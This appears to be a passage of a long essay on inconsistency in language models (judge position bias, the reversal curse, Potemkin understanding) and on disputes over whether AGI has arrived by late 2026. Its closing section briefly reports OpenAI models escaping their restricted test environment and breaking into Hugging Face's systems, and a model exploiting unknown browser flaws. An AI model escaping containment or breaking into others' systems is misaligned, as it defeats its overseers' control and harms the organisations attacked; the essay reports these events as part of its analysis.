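Some of these changes might have happened without a swap. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) includes a control for this, repeating requests unchanged to two specialized decision models. Reordering the options changed the models' answers in 6% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the model and the data. Repeating a request unchanged altered the answer in 1 of 60 comparisons on one data set and in none on the other two. The order of the options therefore probably affected these models' answers, but nobody ran this check on the legal judges' supplementary test.

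A judge can also flip often and still look unbiased. Suppose it sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders. For 20 pairs it picks whichever answer comes first each time, and for another 20 it picks whichever comes second. It flips on 40% of the pairs, but the first position wins exactly half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures this overall imbalance. It found almost none for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and a modest amount for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.038), compared with 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. These figures show that leading models favor a position less than small ones do, but the measure doesn't capture how many verdicts would stay the same if the answers were swapped.

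The same confusion can arise in multiple-choice tests. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model changed its answer to more than half of the questions when the options changed position, whether or not it reasoned first. Reasoning made its accuracy much more even across the option positions, so a tester who measured only accuracy by position would have thought the problem was solved. GPT and Claude models changed their answers less often.

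Averaging the results from both orders can cancel a fixed preference for one position, but the preference isn't always fixed. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that models comparing résumés favored the first option when all the candidates were strong and later ones when the candidates were weaker. Choosing the first of two equally good candidates is not an error in any one case, but as a hiring policy it is unfair to candidates listed later.

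### Facts in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models that learn a fact in one direction can use it in the other. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts that put the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model named the right person from a description 96.7% of the time, but gave the right description from a name only 0.1% of the time.

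Training explains much of this. If A is the composition and B its composer, training on "A is by B" lowers −log p(B | A), the penalty for failing to predict B after A, but doesn't reward the model for predicting A after B. Models could reverse a fact when the researchers put it in the context window. Evidently, they could work with the relation in both directions but couldn't retrieve the fact from their weights in reverse.

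The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew which facts GPT-4 had seen in which order.

Later work suggests that the failure comes from how models are trained. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders largely removes it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered the training data and raised a billion-weight model's score on reversed facts from nearly zero to 50%. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that ordinary next-token training still failed. These are controlled experiments, and no retest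 of the celebrity questions on GPT-6 Astra or its rivals has turned up. Large models' training data already contains well-known facts in both orders, so any remaining gap is most likely for obscure ones.

### Potemkin understanding

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognize one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams rely on this kind of consistency. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule those misunderstandings out. If a model can answer the same questions correctly while misunderstanding the concept in a way no person would, passing the exam doesn't show that it understands the concept. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the story about Prince Potemkin.

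One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example, or edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

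Overall, the models failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% of the time when editing them. When judging examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The published rate for judging is 55% because the researchers doubled the errors so that random guessing would count as 100%.

These results show that a correct definition was poor evidence that a model could use the concept. They don't establish that the models misunderstood in a way no person could. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply, and the researchers support their claim with examples of mistakes instead of scores from people. The rates also don't distinguish a stable misunderstanding from a slip that would disappear on a second attempt. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates aren't reliable estimates for models in late 2026.

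### Checks that need no answer key

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models grade their own work. A model produced an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then, in a separate request, judged whether the example fit the concept. With the same doubling undone, GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. This large difference between models released only months apart suggests that reasoning reduces this kind of contradiction.

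A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. In one example, Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then rejected this answer.

Chess allows a stricter check. A tester takes a position, swaps the colors of all the pieces, flips the board top to bottom and gives the move to the other player. This changes only which side is called White, so White's chances in the original position must equal Black's in the mirrored one. If a model gives White a 70% expected score in the original and Black 40% in the mirrored version, at least one estimate is wrong by 15 percentage points or more. The tester doesn't need to know who is winning, so the check would work even on a system that plays better than any available judge.

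A model can pass such checks and still be wrong. For example, one that rates every position as equal would never contradict itself. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order didn't change their choice, so roughly a third of these stable verdicts were wrong. On pairs where swapping the order did change their choice, they agreed 47–51% of the time. That range is close to 50% almost by definition, because a judge that flips must be right in one order and wrong in the other.

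### Failing an easy task after a hard one

Jagged systems solve some hard problems and fail some easy ones. These results don't contradict each other, because the problems have separate answers. For example, some models solve difficult chess puzzles but also make illegal moves.

*The Position Curse* (2026) reports that models were much worse at finding an item in a list when its position was counted from the end rather than the start. Claude Opus 4.6, which can complete software tasks that take people hours, usually misidentified the second-to-last line of a two-line piece of code. Further training on such questions improved the results, so the weakness is probably due in part to a lack of practice.

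Striking examples are hard to interpret because they are easy to collect. A model that gets 99% of easy questions right still gets 10 out of 1,000 wrong, and people share those ten. A fair test would choose the tasks beforehand, rank them by how many people solve each one, and repeat the easy tasks to see whether the failures persist. The word "usually" in the two-line program example suggests that the failure is persistent, which makes it better evidence than a single wrong answer.

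### People are inconsistent too

Defenders of language models reply that people also fail these tests. Because of the framing effect, more patients accept an operation when a doctor says that 90% survive it than when the doctor says that 10% die. People who know how to subtract still make mistakes, especially when tired. The reply is fair, but showing that people are as inconsistent as models would require testing both on the same items.

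*PRIMEAPE* compares model judges with people, though on their preference for longer responses rather than on the effect of order. The judges chose the longer of two responses in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2% of the same comparisons. Ten of the twelve judges favored length more than people did, but most of the preference was common to both, so without the human figure a reader could have mistaken all of it for a flaw specific to models. Longer answers may also sometimes be better.

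The better-known studies lack a human baseline. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that changing the names wouldn't confuse a schoolchild who understood the math, but they didn't test schoolchildren. There are also no human flip rates for the stories and legal disputes. Measuring a person's flip rate would be slow, because a recruiter who sees the same two résumés in a new order may remember the first decision and repeat it. Showing each order to a different group avoids this, but it measures only the average difference between the groups, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out.

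Models compare less favorably with people on reversed facts. People also find it harder to recall a list, such as the alphabet, backward than forward. But Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as the one in GPT-3, whose accuracy fell from 96.7% to almost nothing when the question reversed the order of the facts.

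## Deciding what a failure shows about general intelligence

A model that picks a different job applicant because the order of two résumés is swapped has failed a test of consistency. Whether the failure is also evidence against general intelligence depends on further assumptions, which people often leave unstated. Most arguments about this take one of four forms.

| Argument | What it assumes besides the failure |
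|---|---|
| Definition | General intelligence includes the ability |
| Memorized patterns | A system that understood what it gets right wouldn't fail like this |
| Shared cause | Several gaps come from one missing ability, usually continual learning |
| New method | More data and computing power won't close the gap, and the method that would is far off |

### When the definition includes the ability

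The dispute is over who chooses the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (February 2026), argued that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that people who say AGI has arrived have weakened the definition.

A comment in the journal *Nature*, quoted in Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*, drew a reply when it claimed that "by reasonable standards, including Turing's own, we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent." It assumes that humans have general intelligence, and starts from a common informal standard, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

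The best reply to the argument from definition is that people lack abilities too. Someone with severe amnesia may reason well but remember nothing of the conversation the next day, yet few would say they had lost general intelligence. If that's right, lasting memory isn't essential to it. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that their standard is a well-educated adult with a full set of abilities, which a person with amnesia doesn't meet. Both positions are reasonable, because the first treats general intelligence as a kind of mind and the second treats it as a level of ability. The older usage, competence across "a wide range" of environments, doesn't settle the matter because it sets no threshold.

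### Whether odd failures reveal memorized patterns

A child who understands subtraction shouldn't subtract five kiwis from a total because they were small. When a model does, critics infer that its correct answers came from patterns in its training data and that it will fail on problems those patterns don't cover. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" in an October 2025 lecture, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

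A model's failures can come from a different part of the system than its successes. Khoja and Hiscott describe a visual IQ test on which the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Their scores on the text version were high enough to beat most people. An engineer found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic greatly lowered models' scores. In both cases, the models probably had trouble reading the picture rather than reasoning about it.

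Successes on problems with no known answer are stronger evidence against pure memorization. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how quickly models improved at mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 one reached olympiad gold, and in 2026 models began solving open research problems. People at first suspected that similar solutions were already in the literature, but this is harder to believe of the hundreds of results OpenAI has since published, if they hold up.

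Calling a model a statistical approximation doesn't settle the question either. Google DeepMind's chess network only approximates Stockfish's evaluations, yet it plays very well in positions it has never seen.

Marcus's emphasis has changed. On 3 September, Marcus (2026) said in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had long argued for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games contained such models. He called the robustness of that capability "THE key question". This is a better question than whether a model understands or memorizes, because a model may do some of each and testers can measure robustness.

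### Whether one missing ability explains the others

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next. No student learns to play, however good the instructions become. If the lack of continual learning causes weak long-term planning, poor memory and bad judgment on the job, improving anything else will achieve little.

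Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that something other than learning on the job limits models on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, software agents couldn't match people who had just three hours, which leaves little time to learn on the job. He also thought that models' learning differed from human learning in degree. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but they were improving at both.

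Failures within a single short conversation support Greenblatt's view. A model that judges two answers has both in its context window, so a lack of lasting memory can't explain why it changes its verdict when they switch places. The same is true of a chess model that receives the board and the legal moves and still gives away its queen. Even if continual learning would have corrected these habits by now, that wouldn't show that its absence causes them.

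The argument is more convincing for work that lasts months, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks learning within the context window may be enough even then. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, from the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, he places such learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, restates the case that if a new employee needs six months to become productive, a system could keep those six months in its context. That is about 30 million tokens at the rate assumed earlier for an office worker. Patel objects more to the method than to the size, because he thinks people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere.

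If several gaps share one cause, one advance could close them all, so a shared cause also wouldn't show that AGI is far away. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight changes may be closer than people assume, and that AGI could therefore come sooner if no other major obstacle appears.

### Whether a gap needs a new method

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances by size into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" such as pretrained transformers. In October 2025 they thought only continual learning needed a standard breakthrough.

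LeCun has argued that models may need more fundamental advances to understand how the physical world behaves. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge that results on IntPhys 2, a Meta test in which models judge how physically plausible videos are, give this view some support. The best models of the time did only slightly better than chance.

Marcus argues more broadly that scaling, the practice of using more data and computing power, could stop improving models, because the "scaling laws" that describe this improvement are observations about past models. He says he has heard for a quarter century that a little more data would solve the remaining problems.

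Even if a gap needs a new method, that method could arrive soon. Patel, for example, shortened his forecast for superintelligence without deciding that the gap had closed. In Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that if a human-like learner were close, the laboratories' approach of training on tasks with checkable results would be "doomed". By 13 November 2026, he expected superintelligence by 2030 because he thought AI would soon do AI research as well as the best people. Eleven days later, in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still called GPT-6 "narrow intelligence" and said "it can't be my video editor".

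One reply to Patel's 2025 essay had already made a similar argument. It gave even odds that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028, four years before his date, because automated research would speed up the search.

### What happened to the predicted limits

Several claims about what models can't do are now old enough to check.

| Claimed limit | Source and date | Status in late November 2026 | What changed |
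|---|---|---|---|
| Models can't solve planning problems with disguised names | PlanBench studies, 2022–2023 | Gone for small problems | Reasoning training, then newer models |
| Reasoning models collapse on long puzzles | Apple researchers, June 2025 | Doubtful: newer models write valid plans of hundreds of steps for other puzzles | Newer models |
| AI will need more actions than people to learn a new game | ARC Prize, before March 2026 | Gone for its own games | A newer model and a harness that kept its reasoning |
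| AI has only even odds of doing a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028 | Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | Undecided | Better computer use |
| AI has only even odds of learning office work as a person does by 2032 | Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | Undecided, with the gap still there | Saved notes; retraining in a few products |

Language models have become better at using computers but are still unreliable. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers longer workflows. OpenAI says Astra can draft a tax return from a wage statement. Patel's test is much harder, because the system would also have to find missing receipts and email people for invoices.

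Optimists have made mistakes too. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported a prediction by Sholto Douglas of Anthropic that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. With five weeks of the year left, no leading general assistant was known to learn from its work the way an employee does.

Scale alone explains few of these changes. Models became much better at disguised planning problems after reasoning training, which Khoja and Hiscott count as a breakthrough. Critics may well have been right that bigger versions of the 2023 models wouldn't be enough, but anyone who concluded that success was decades away was wrong.

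Patel's essay of June 2026 tries to explain why some limits last longer than others. He argues that progress is fast when software can check the result and a model can practice the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. Puzzles, proofs and games allow this. Computer use allows it only partly, because a shopping site will block a thousand agents practicing its checkout. An election can't be rerun at all. Patel's explanation fits the table, but he proposed it after many of the results were known, and the table contains a few well-known claims, not a representative sample. Future results would be a fairer test. If he is right, computer use should improve quickly once companies build good copies of common software, while learning one client's taste should remain difficult.

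Some limits have moved instead of disappearing. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, accepts that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry. That claim differs from "models can't do research mathematics" and needs a separate test.

### A procedure for classing a gap

It should take more than a high score to call a gap closed, and more than one glaring failure to call it open. The following steps sort a gap into one of four classes.

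1. Before testing, fix the ability, the system, the people to compare it with, the budget and the pass mark.
2. Give the newest system and the people the same new tasks under the same conditions.
3. If the system misses the mark, run an earlier system on the same tasks. The gap has **narrowed** if the new system does better by more than chance would explain. Otherwise it is **open**.
4. If the system reaches the mark, check whether any software around the model performs the step that the claim is about. If so, the system has **worked around** the gap.
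5. If not, test the same ability with a different kind of task. The gap is **closed** if the system passes again. If it fails, or nobody has run the second test, the gap is closed only for the first kind of task.

Whether a gap has been closed or only worked around depends on how the claim is worded. A model that sends 45 − 17 to a calculator has worked around a gap in doing arithmetic, but if the claim is only that the product gives customers wrong totals, the calculator may close the gap. Every verdict should also include the model, the harness and the date.

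### An unfamiliar game, classed from start to finish

The claim that AI needs more actions than people to learn an unfamiliar puzzle game could be tested by comparing GPT-6 Astra with the people who finished each level of ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's tests. A typical finisher would use fewer actions than the group's median on about half the levels, so a reasonable pass mark is for GPT-6 Astra to do the same. The test would limit the system's actions but not its computation.

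Astra played private games, so the tasks were new enough for the second step, though OpenAI could have trained it on similar ones. Astra also had unlimited computing time between moves. That matters little here because the claim is about actions, but it would matter for a claim about time or cost.

Astra reached the mark easily with the Provider Adapter, using fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

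The fourth step is the hardest. The adapter preserves Astra's reasoning but adds no knowledge of the games, so it doesn't do the learning. The adapter therefore counts as part of the system for this claim, rather than a workaround.

The Standard harness is the right test of a different claim, that a model can't decide for itself what to write down and remember. Astra scored far higher with it than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but well below its own score with the adapter, so this gap in models' abilities has narrowed.

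ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so a high score in PRO-LONG couldn't support a comparison with people.

The last step needs a different kind of game. AI GameStore would suit this step, but its published scores are for models from 2025, which all scored far below the human level. Patel said on 24 November 2026 that fast mastery of new video games was still "one of the key ways that humans are different from current AIs", though he cited no new test.

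As of September 2026, Astra with the Provider Adapter has closed the gap on short, turn-based puzzle games. The models of 2025 still had a gap on video games in general, and nobody has published a retest with Astra.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. This result can't establish AGI by that definition because it shows success at only one kind of skill. But a lasting failure to acquire even one skill that humans can acquire is enough to show that a system doesn't meet the definition.

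### Who says AGI is here, and what they mean

On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Days earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term".

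ARC Prize wrote of the same model, Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", but it didn't dispute the results. The foundation's Greg Kamradt said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

In his newsletter One Useful Thing on 9 November, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He defined AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. The model had recreated a 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden, and Mollick found no major errors. But the model produced a joyless first version and a childish second one without detecting either problem. It also wrote a promising research paper that ran to 182 pages, because it answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything.

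These are gaps in taste and judgment, which are harder to score than an illegal chess move. Mollick's evidence is also hard for others to check. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thought it fair to assume that Mollick was honest and found the evidence convincing on that basis, but couldn't afford to repeat the tests. Mollick had already applied "Jagged AGI" to o3 and Gemini 2.5 in April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, so the label has covered models of very different ability.

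In October, Hassabis told Mint that he expected AGI within two to three years. Earlier in the year, his estimate had been three to five years. Khoja and Hiscott, with input from Hendrycks, wrote in October 2025 that AI was "a standard breakthrough and business-as-usual research away from AGI". Marcus wrote in September 2026 that success on ARC-AGI was "great and impressive" but no proof of AGI. Kahn reported in January 2026 that LeCun thought language models would never reach humanlike intelligence.

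If two people still disagree after adopting the same definition, they disagree about the evidence. Much of the disagreement between Brockman and Hassabis would disappear if they shared a definition. Earlier in 2026 Brockman had described AGI as jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, which is close to Mollick's standard. Hassabis requires the full cognitive range of the human brain. Someone could accept everything Brockman says about Astra and still agree with Hassabis that AGI is years away.

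A weak definition can make AGI much easier to claim. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared AGI achieved, defining it as an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Huang repeated the claim in September without giving a specific definition, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). In the same article, Marcus objects that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate.

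Disagreements about the future depend more on evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two forecasters how likely AI was to become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo said more than 50%, and Ege Erdil said about 20%. A shared definition of AGI wouldn't resolve that difference, or settle whether Amodei is right about learning in context or LeCun is right about language models.

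### Work and danger without AGI

A system doesn't have to be AGI to change how people work. Mollick wrote in *The Overhang* (One Useful Thing, September 2026) that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are already enough for "transformative impact in large sections of the economy". Patel was more skeptical in June 2025, estimating that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped then. He reasoned that systems that can't learn how a firm works can do many subtasks but can't replace an employee. The two views are compatible, since a job can change a great deal without disappearing.

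According to Patel, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI research was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. People or software can check the results of those tasks. Checking is harder for work like Mollick's research paper, which he spent less than an hour on and whose results no human has fully checked.

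A single strength can make a model dangerous, as in two cases that required neither lasting memory nor good judgment about poetry. OpenAI classed Astra as "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Business Standard reports that in testing it found and used two such flaws in V8, the part of Google's browser that runs web programs. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI models in testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

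Inconsistency may limit useful work more than it limits attacks. An assistant that pays invoices has to be right nearly every time, while an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. A method that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Defenders may notice the failed attempts, which makes repetition risky, but a low success rate alone does not make a system safe.

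Some warnings are about systems that don't exist yet. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Today's gaps count against that forecast only if they are likely to last the year and such a system would need the missing abilities.
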